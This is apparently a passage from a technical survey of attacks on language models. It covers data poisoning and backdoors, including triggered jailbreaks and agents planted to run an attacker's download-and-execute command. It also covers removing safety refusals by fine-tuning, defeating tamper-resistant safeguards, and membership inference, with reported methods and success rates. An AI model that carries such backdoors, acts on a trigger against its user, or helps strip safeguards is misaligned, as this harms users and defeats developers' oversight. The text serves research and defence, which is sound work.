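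Limiting the number of flagged queries changes the best strategy for searching along a line. Halving the range each time finds a boundary among 1,024 positions in ten queries, of which five are flagged on average. An attacker limited to one flagged query has to move forward one position at a time from the safe side, which may take 1,023 queries. With two, the attacker can take longer steps until the first flag, then return to the last safe position and move one position at a time from there, which takes at most 45 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks on image classifiers that cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases by sending many more queries in total.

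Nearly every failed jailbreak attempt is a harmful request that a filter might flag, and PAIR could send dozens of them for a single goal. Developing attacks on an open model, or on a substitute trained with harmless questions, exposes the attacker much less, so transfer may be attractive even when its success rate is low.

Of the features of jailbreaks, conversation has the least precedent in classical adversarial machine learning. An image classifier labels a picture the same way regardless of earlier inputs, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on the whole conversation so far. PAIR did not exploit this, because it sent each prompt to the target without any history. Xu and colleagues describe a separate group of attacks in which earlier turns gradually lead the model to accept a request it would otherwise refuse. A filter that checks messages one at a time may find each of them harmless.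 A refusal also stays in the history and may make the model more cautious, but on most services the attacker can start a new conversation.

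## Poisoned training data and backdoors

Evasion and ordinary jailbreaks don't change a model's weights, so the attacker has to find an input that produces the wrong output. A poisoner acts before training ends and tries to put a known weakness into the finished model. This can save the attacker from having to search for such an input, but success depends on a training run that someone else controls.

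### Choosing data for someone else's training run

Poisoning is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the developer looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest loss on the training set. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses up to $k$ poisoned examples $P$ to add to the clean training set $S$:

$$\min_{|P|\le k} L(\theta^*(P)), \qquad \theta^*(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in S\cup P}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i).$$

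The attacker's loss $L$ is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. The attacker controls only $P$, which affects $L$ only through the weights that training produces.

Suppose a spam filter counts the links in a message and blocks it if the count is above the midpoint between the averages for normal mail and for spam. Its training set has 100 normal messages with an average of 1 link and 100 spam messages with an average of 9, so the threshold is 5. An attacker who wants to deliver a message with 6 links adds extra messages to the training set, and the filter's owner labels them as normal. The threshold passes 6 once the average for normal mail passes 3. That takes 26 extra messages with 11 links each, but only 12 with 20 links each. To compare the two choices, the attacker has to work out what the filter would learn from each, which requires computing an average here but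 a whole training run for a neural network.

This attacker has one target input and can send it unchanged once the filter has retrained. A backdoor has a broader objective. If $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y'$ is the output the attacker wants and $y$ is the correct one, the attacker's loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_x \ell(f_\theta(T(x)),y')+\sum_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

The first sum makes the trigger work on any input, including ones the attacker has never seen. The second keeps the model's behaviour normal without the trigger, so that ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. But someone has to put the trigger into the input each time. Attackers who want to ruin a model for all its users, or bias it against some of them, need no trigger.

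Backdoor attackers usually add examples that pair the trigger with the output they want and rely on the model to learn the association during training, rather than solving the outer problem.

### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train an image classifier. The customer specifies the network's design and accepts the result if it does well on test images the company has not seen. The company is the attacker and controls the whole training process, but Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly through the data, by adding copies of training images with a trigger inserted and a false label.

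BadNets first used a single bright pixel as the trigger, placed in a corner that is always dark in ordinary images of handwritten digits. It trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean data. On images with the trigger, the networks gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

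Gu and colleagues then attacked a detector that sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They aimed to make it classify stop signs as speed limits when a trigger was present, in this case a picture about the size of a sticky note. This worked on 90 to 94 per cent of stop signs, depending on the picture. The detector also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a note stuck to it as a speed limit.

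Average accuracy on clean signs hardly changed with two of the pictures, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent with the third. A customer who checked each class separately might therefore have noticed a problem.

The last experiment tested whether the backdoor would survive further training. A second user downloaded the US detector and retrained it on clean Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. The retrained detector classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the trigger. A detector without the backdoor scored 72.7 per cent on clean signs and 70.2 per cent on signs with the trigger, so most of the drop came from the backdoor.

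This was a fairly easy test for the backdoor to survive. The second user replaced only the final layers, as was common practice, and left unchanged the layers where Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. The attacker also lost control over the output, because the trigger now caused various errors instead of one chosen label.

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples. An adversarial example exploits an accidental flaw in a model nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor relies on a network's normal ability to recognise a feature of the input and respond to it.

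### A jailbreak backdoor from human feedback

Safety training gives attackers a similar opportunity, because the scoring model used in reinforcement learning is trained on people's comparisons of answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who is one of the people comparing answers. The attacker adds a secret trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better.

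To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr took a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, added a trigger to a random share of the conversations and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the scoring model preferred the answer that people had judged safer:

| Poisoned share of comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
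|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning half a per cent of the conversations, only 212 of them, was enough to make the scoring model rate the harmful answer higher in most pairs with the trigger. Up to this point the attack closely resembles the one in *BadNets*, because the scoring model has a narrow task and the attacker supplies false labels.

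The language model itself was harder to corrupt. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared in the final chatbot only when about 5 per cent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100 conversations, were poisoned. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes the answers and the scoring model rates them, so the attacker can no longer choose or label them. The reward for harmful answers therefore has an effect only when the language model happens to write one. Three per cent was enough if training went through the data twice or if all the poisoned conversations were about one topic, but a backdoor trained on one topic worked poorly on others.

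The trigger works on any request because it reverses a general preference instead of teaching particular answers. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning with a penalty, scoring refusals higher by $10\beta$ cut the ratio of compliance to refusal from 9 to about 0.0004. If the trigger reverses the scores, the same formula gives a ratio of

$$9\,e^{10}\approx 200{,}000,$$

so the model almost always complies. A user who knows the trigger can add it to any request and needs no further jailbreak.

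Rando and Tramèr believe that reinforcement learning makes the backdoor so general. When they trained models to imitate the poisoned answers without reinforcement learning, the trigger did not work on new requests. Later experiments suggest that this result depends on the setup. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a jailbreak backdoor by imitation alone, poisoning 90 of the examples that taught refusals, or 2 per cent. The backdoor worked on over 90 per cent of harmful questions kept out of training.

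The 5 per cent figure also rests on assumptions that favour the attacker. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the comparisons and that the developer reuses the same requests for reinforcement learning. They also included the poisoned conversations in an earlier stage of imitation training, although they report that the attack works without this. But Sanderson and colleagues found that, on a model with 1.7 billion weights, poisoning 5 per cent of the comparisons had no meaningful effect after reinforcement learning unless the attacker had also poisoned the earlier stage.

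### The number of poisoned documents

Pre-training data is easier for an outsider to reach than human feedback, because developers collect it from the public web. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, estimate that an attacker who edits Wikipedia just before its regular snapshots could control about 0.27 per cent of a typical pre-training set. But a fixed percentage becomes a very large amount of text as training sets grow. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens.

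Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of size and data, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

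The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability a language model gives to a typical token, so it is high for random text. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough.

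The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, this is:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest and was just as vulnerable. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the training data, the attack on the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

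In the toy spam filter, by contrast, ten times as much normal mail would mean the attacker needed 118 messages instead of 12, because every clean message pulls the average back. Clean text probably does much less to weaken a backdoor, because it hardly ever contains the trigger and so rarely trains the model against responding to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution.

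Gibberish is not a jailbreak, because it gives the user nothing forbidden. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to converse or refuse requests. They also planted a second harmless behaviour, switching from English to German, in a model with 6.9 billion weights. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data.

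In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a jailbreak backdoor during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger was present. Increasing the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The same held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The evidence for a near-constant number of poisoned examples therefore covers jailbreak backdoors planted through fine-tuning data, but not through pre-training data.

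The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to teach a model with 4 billion weights to make hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Clean data still mattered for keeping the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of inputs without the trigger.

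Rando and Tramèr suggested that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number, because training twice on data that was 3 per cent poisoned had less effect than training once on data that was 5 per cent poisoned. But they never varied the size of the data set, and the second pass only repeated the same examples, so their experiment can't really separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

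### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A chatbot goes through several more stages of training after pre-training. Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison lasts through them. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then gave them clean training in helpfulness and safety. They planted four behaviours in separate models:

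| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Effect after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the confidential text in the prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models, for models above 1 billion weights |
| Preferring one product, or believing a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

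The jailbreak was the only behaviour that did not survive. The trigger still changed those models' answers, often into incoherent text, but a judge did not find them more harmful. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. In those experiments the attacker had fine-tuned an already trained model on a large amount of malicious data, which requires far more access than putting text on a web page.

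The gibberish backdoor survived safety training at much lower doses, down to 0.001 per cent of the data, or a million tokens. Souly and colleagues needed about half that amount to plant a similar behaviour, so making a simple backdoor survive safety training may take little extra poisoned data. They did not test whether their own backdoor survived it, although some later researchers credit them with showing that it did.

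Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are language models that act on a computer by running commands. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights from scratch, again with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, and then put them through three stages of clean training. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program.

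Hu and colleagues let the agent try each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. With the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file name that could occur in ordinary work, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of symbols. These figures are higher than the success rate per attempt would be, since a prompt with an 8 per cent chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 32 tries about 93 per cent of the time. However, an attacker may need only one success if the command can take over a user's machine.

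The attack succeeded more often on larger models. With the ordinary file names, it worked 13.1 per cent of the time on the model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9 per cent of the time on the one with 1.7 billion. Success also depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the behaviour. On the largest model, imitation conversations, the format Zhang and colleagues had used, succeeded only 3.2 per cent of the time, compared with 92.7 per cent for ordinary prose that described the behaviour as a fact. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how well a jailbreak can survive, but neither paper tested a jailbreak planted through prose.

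The backdoor makes the agents act on the attacker's behalf against a user who has asked for something harmless, so it is not a jailbreak. Its effect resembles that of prompt injection, except that the instruction comes from the training data.

Sanderson and colleagues tested later safety training against jailbreak backdoors planted during fine-tuning, and the first results were reassuring. A round of training on clean human preference data cut the attack success rate to nearly zero in all four of their models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion weights. This held for both reinforcement learning and a simpler method that trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

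When the researchers also poisoned the second stage, they found that the backdoor had been weakened but not removed. With the simpler method, the attack succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time after they poisoned 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples and at most 1 per cent of the preferences. When they poisoned only the preferences, they needed 2 per cent to reach the same level. With reinforcement learning, poisoning either stage alone was not enough at the levels tested, but poisoning both restored the backdoor. A developer who tests each data source separately could therefore conclude that both are harmless.

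An attacker with more control over training can do better. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies a model that several parties train together on their own computers, where one party tampers with the weights during training. In a model with 1 billion weights, the resulting jailbreak backdoor still worked on more than 60 per cent of unsafe prompts after safety training. The attacker had to add it gradually, because safety training erased a version added all at once. This attacker resembles the company in *BadNets* more than someone who posts text on the web, so the result is weak evidence about poisoned data.

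### Poisoning classifiers and poisoning chatbots

Rando and colleagues compare poisoning in the two fields and argue that language models make it harder to define, carry out and test. One reason they give is that classical models had a single training stage, whereas a chatbot has several, each with its own data and each able to overwrite the effects of earlier stages. The Swedish traffic-sign model is an early exception to the single stage. But the later stages of a chatbot's training are much more varied, and poison in one stage can make poison in another more effective, a problem that did not arise in *BadNets*.

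The planted behaviour is also less definite. An attacker on a classifier wants one particular label, and anyone can check whether it appears. The backdoors in language models range from equally simple behaviours to quite vague ones, and so do the tests for them:

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | A chosen wrong label | Compare the label |
| Souly and colleagues, pre-training | Gibberish | Measure perplexity |
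| Hu and colleagues | One fixed command | Search the output for the command |
| Zhang and colleagues, jailbreak | Harmful answers | A safety classifier |
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers | A scoring model trained on clean data |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Harmful answers | GPT-4o as judge |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Harmful answers | People read the answers |

The four experiments with harmful answers each used a different kind of judge, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Only the first two rows of the table and the command backdoor have exact tests, which makes those three results more reliable, but none of them is a jailbreak.

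Safety training also opposes a jailbreak backdoor more directly than retraining opposed the backdoor in *BadNets*. The Swedish retraining data contained no signs with the trigger, and nobody was trying to remove a backdoor. Safety training examples also lack the trigger, but they reward the model for refusing harmful requests, which the backdoor teaches it to answer when the trigger is present. Rando and colleagues describe this conflict as a basic difference between the two fields.

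It is unclear how much the conflict with safety training explains. Later training also conflicts with producing gibberish, since every example shows a coherent answer, yet the gibberish survived in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained. They suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn something as complex as a coherent harmful answer, which fits the incoherent replies they saw. But the models that Sanderson and colleagues trained had clearly learned the jailbreak before clean preference training suppressed it, so conflict with safety training seems a better explanation there.

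The same conflict makes poisoned data harder to find. Rando and Tramèr note that data for safety training is supposed to contain harmful requests and harmful answers, because the model has to learn which answers to avoid. A developer therefore can't find the poisoned examples by looking for harmful text, or remove them by deleting all of it. In a classical attack on a handwritten digit classifier, anyone who looks at a poisoned image can see the odd bright pixel and the wrong label.

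Testing a poisoning attack means retraining the model for every choice of poisoned data. Gu and colleagues could train 90 digit classifiers for a single experiment, but Rando and colleagues point out that one training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars. Researchers have therefore worked with small models or short runs. Zhang and colleagues used about 5 per cent of the data available for their type of model, and Hu and colleagues could do only one run at each of their lowest doses. At those doses, the success rate was 0.8 per cent with 0.01 per cent of the data poisoned and 1.4 per cent with 0.0005 per cent poisoned. They attribute the higher success rate at the lower dose to chance.

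The pre-training results all come from models with at most 13 billion weights, so applying them to the largest commercial models is an extrapolation. The trends that Souly et al. and Hu et al. found give no reason to expect that size alone will protect a model.

The cost of retraining limits attackers too, since they can't test thousands of poisoned data sets the way a jailbreaker tests prompts. They have to guess which data will work without seeing the training process. But once the chatbot is public, they can check whether the guess was right by typing the trigger and reading the answer.

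## Removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Unlike an attacker who poisons training data, anyone who downloads a language model's weights can run the training themselves, and some companies will train a model on a customer's data for a fee. Either way, a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a chatbot's refusals, and the attacker can then ask for forbidden material in plain words.

### Why nobody attacked classifiers this way

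Rando and colleagues point out that the strongest attackers in classical research could read a model's weights but not alter them. Letting them fine-tune an image classifier would have made the problem trivial, because they could train it to be inaccurate.

A spammer would gain nothing by retraining a private copy of a spam filter to accept everything, because the recipient's copy would still block the spam. But a chatbot's forbidden answer is useful wherever the model runs, so an attacker needs only a private copy. Fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals while leaving its knowledge, and the attacker may not care if some of its other abilities suffer.

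The company in *BadNets* also changed a model's weights, but it had to deceive its customer into accepting and using the classifier it returned. Someone who fine-tunes a chatbot for private use doesn't need to deceive anyone.

### Open weights and fine-tuning services

The two routes to fine-tuning give the attacker very different powers:

| | Holder of downloaded weights | Customer of a fine-tuning service |
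|---|---|---|
| Can change | Every weight, the internal states and any filter supplied with the model | The training examples and perhaps a few settings |
| Developer can see | Nothing after the download | The uploaded examples, the finished model and later queries |
| Developer can still do | Nothing about existing copies | Reject the data, add refusal examples, test the model or withdraw it |

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't control who uses it or filter its inputs and outputs, so any safeguard has to be in the weights.

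The terms "white-box" and "black-box" do not fully describe an attacker who uses a fine-tuning service. The attacker never sees the weights, so the access is black-box, but can change them through fine-tuning, which white-box attackers on image classifiers could not do.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested both routes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own computers and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where the only setting they could control was the number of passes through the data. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the developers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share with the worst score, before and after fine-tuning:

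| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful (best result) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
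| Dolly, another ordinary set | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own system prompt.

Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and took five weight updates on Llama-2. So little training can't have added much knowledge of harmful subjects. It must mostly have restored access to knowledge the models already contained. This fits the earlier finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, since fine-tuning would then only have to make a harmful opening likely again.

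The last two rows involve no attacker. People who fine-tune a chatbot for an ordinary purpose can weaken its safeguards without noticing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to refuse harmful requests. Larger updates to the weights generally weakened the safeguards more.

A company that runs a fine-tuning service has several possible defences, and the researchers found gaps in each one they tried:

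- Screening the data: a GPT-4 judge caught all 100 openly harmful examples, but neither it nor any other tool flagged the examples of obedience.
- Adding refusals: mixing 100 refusal examples with the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the original 1.8.
- Testing the finished model: the researchers planted a backdoor, so that the model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of ordinary requests and 63.3 per cent of those with the trigger.

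The service's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. These results are dated, since both models are several generations old and OpenAI may well have changed its checks after the researchers reported the problem.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent fine-tuning from removing safeguards even when the attacker has the weights. A few researchers had already attempted something similar on image classifiers and smaller text models. The 2024 paper's threat model covers attackers who can do a limited amount of fine-tuning, for example 500 steps, each of which is one update of the weights. It excludes anyone with the resources for a large part of the original training, because such a person could build a model without safeguards.

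Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, adds an initial safeguard and then repeats this cycle:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the dangerous ability the copy has recovered.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.
4. In the same adjustment, penalise any loss of ability on harmless text.

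If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$ on the weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[L_{\text{danger}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{general}}(\theta).$$

One loss measures the danger that remains after an attack, the other measures the damage to general ability, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their relative importance. The method is close to the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used on images, except that the simulated attacker changes weights instead of pixels.

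The defense depended heavily on the choice of $L_{\text{danger}}$. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked throughout the simulated attack. Maximizing the attacker's own loss, the more obvious choice, disrupted only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing scores 25 per cent. The results after fine-tuning are averages over up to 26 attacks, and RMU is an earlier method of removing knowledge:

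| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The protection reduced accuracy on unrelated questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent of the time against the ordinary one.

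An average can also hide a complete failure. If 22 attacks left a model at 28 per cent and four restored it to 70 per cent, the average would be about 34 per cent, close to the biosecurity result, but an attacker would need only one of those four. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR held up unevenly against some kinds of fine-tuning, including methods that train only a few weights.

### Failures in later tests

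Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-ran published attacks on TAR and on RepNoise, which trains a model to represent harmful text internally as something close to random noise. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data and settings, shuffled only the order of the attacker's training examples, and ran each attack five times. In two of the settings, the model from the most harmful run was almost as harmful as one without the defence. TAR also failed when the random seed changed. An attacker whose first attempt failed could run the program again.

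*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, had already reported this sensitivity. The defence withstood three passes through the attacker's data with one random seed, but the same kind of attack defeated it in one pass with another seed.

Other small changes, such as using a different implementation of the same training procedure or a slightly different prompt format in the test, also made the defences look much weaker. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend narrower claims, which they compare to the ratings for safes. One rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

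Rando and colleagues explain that defences against fine-tuning are harder to test than image classifiers because a tester has to search over changes to the weights, which often outnumber the inputs by a thousand to one. The tester also has many more settings to choose, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that safeguards can also be weakened without fine-tuning. The paper tested two defences, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The main attack edits the weights directly, without further training, to weaken a pattern associated with refusing. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate from 2 to 73 per cent against SEAM and from 5 to 26 per cent against TAR. Without either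 defence, the rate rose from 13 to 85 per cent.

These rates count a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it. When Kuo and colleagues chose a single version in advance, it still succeeded on 58 per cent of requests against SEAM, but on only 6 per cent against TAR. The results for TAR are less certain than those for SEAM, because the paper gives both 33 and 77 per cent for what appears to be the same search on another set of requests.

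TAR's threat model covered only fine-tuning, so this attack does not contradict the original claim, but someone with the weights can use other attacks too. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources. *TamperTest* (2026) addresses a different weakness in testing by tracking a model's safety and general ability throughout an attack instead of comparing only the start and the end.

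### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

Kuo and colleagues conclude that the defences they tested suppress harmful knowledge without removing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead tried to stop models from acquiring the knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. They used a list of terms to identify suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which of these to remove. The strictest filter removed 8.42 per cent of the pre-training documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training and did not measurably reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

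O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as much as models with existing defences added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material.

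After filtering, an attacker has to teach the model a science rather than restore a suppressed ability, so ten examples are no longer enough. The attacker needs good training material, and O'Brien and colleagues expect this to become the main obstacle. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for building the data sets and questions their tests relied on.

The computation is cheap by comparison. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates its cost at about $200. This figure is better read as a lower bound, because the filtered models were still resisting the attack when the test ended.

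The post also argues that no safeguard can cost more to defeat than training an equivalent model from scratch, and that this limit is falling. If effective costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, a rate the post calls uncertain, a safeguard would have to cost more than $700,000 to break today to still cost $10,000 to break in three years. The post also reports finding no published measurements of how resistance changes with a model's size, so the result for a model with 6.9 billion weights is a weak guide to larger models.

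O'Brien and colleagues tested several other limits of filtering. A filtered model could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, such as one a search tool might supply. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such passages. The researchers note that an attacker who can find the right passage may gain little from the model, since a person could read the passage directly.

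The evidence is also narrow, because it comes from multiple-choice questions about biology that is not itself dangerous, asked of models that had no chat training. Filtering also seems to work better against harmful knowledge than against harmful behaviour. Models trained on data without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise knowledge, while being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request does not. If so, filtering can limit the information an attacker gets from a jailbroken model, but it can't stop fine-tuning from removing the model's refusals.

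### Poisoning, evasion or a third kind

A customer who uses a fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards can reasonably be called a data poisoner, because they change only the training data. Screening the data is a natural defence against both this attack and classical poisoning. However, the customer supplies the whole fine-tuning set instead of slipping a few examples into someone else's, and is also the person who wants the resulting model.

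Fine-tuning to remove safeguards could be classed as evasion because Qi, Zeng and colleagues give their attacker the same objective as someone who writes jailbreak prompts. Both attacks also begin after the developer has finished safety training. But evasion works by altering the input, whereas a model fine-tuned this way complies with undisguised requests.

Neither term fits someone who edits downloaded weights directly, as Kuo and colleagues did. Tamirisa and colleagues call attacks on the weights "tampering", and it seems best to add a third class with that name. It differs from the model poisoning in NIST's index, where the victim is whoever receives the altered model. Tampering also covers customers of a fine-tuning service, who can reach the weights only by uploading data. The company running the service can inspect that data before training begins, so it still has good reason to borrow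 defences from research on poisoning.

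## Attacks on privacy and fairness

An attack on privacy is meant to reveal information about a model's training data, and an attack on fairness is meant to make the model treat one group of people worse than another. Researchers attacked classifiers in both ways before there were chatbots to jailbreak. An attacker sometimes has to bypass a chatbot's safeguards to do either, but often no safeguard blocks the attack.

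### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a particular record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. This can reveal private information. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, carried out the attack with black-box access to classifiers that returned a probability for every class. A model often gives more confident answers on its training examples than on new ones, and the attacker must learn to recognise the difference. Shokri and colleagues did this with shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on similar data. The attacker knows which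 records went into each shadow model, so they can train another classifier to tell from a model's output whether a record was in its training data.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested an attack that infers whether a record was in a model's training data. Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained the target models on 10,000 shopping records. Half of the test records were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94 per cent against Google's model and 74 per cent against Amazon's.

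Success depended heavily on overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. The table shows results for Google's service on the task of sorting shoppers into different numbers of classes. Precision is the share of records labelled as members that really were members.

| Classes | Model's accuracy on training data | Model's accuracy on new data | Attack's precision |
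|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because one of Amazon's models was more overfitted than Google's but leaked less. A model with more classes also gives the attacker more probabilities to examine.

### A threshold on the loss

Shadow models take a lot of work. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reported that a much simpler attack came surprisingly close to the same accuracy. The attacker computes the loss on the record and guesses "member" if

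$$\ell(f(x),y)<\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold of the attacker's choice. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so a probability of 90 per cent means a loss of about 0.1.

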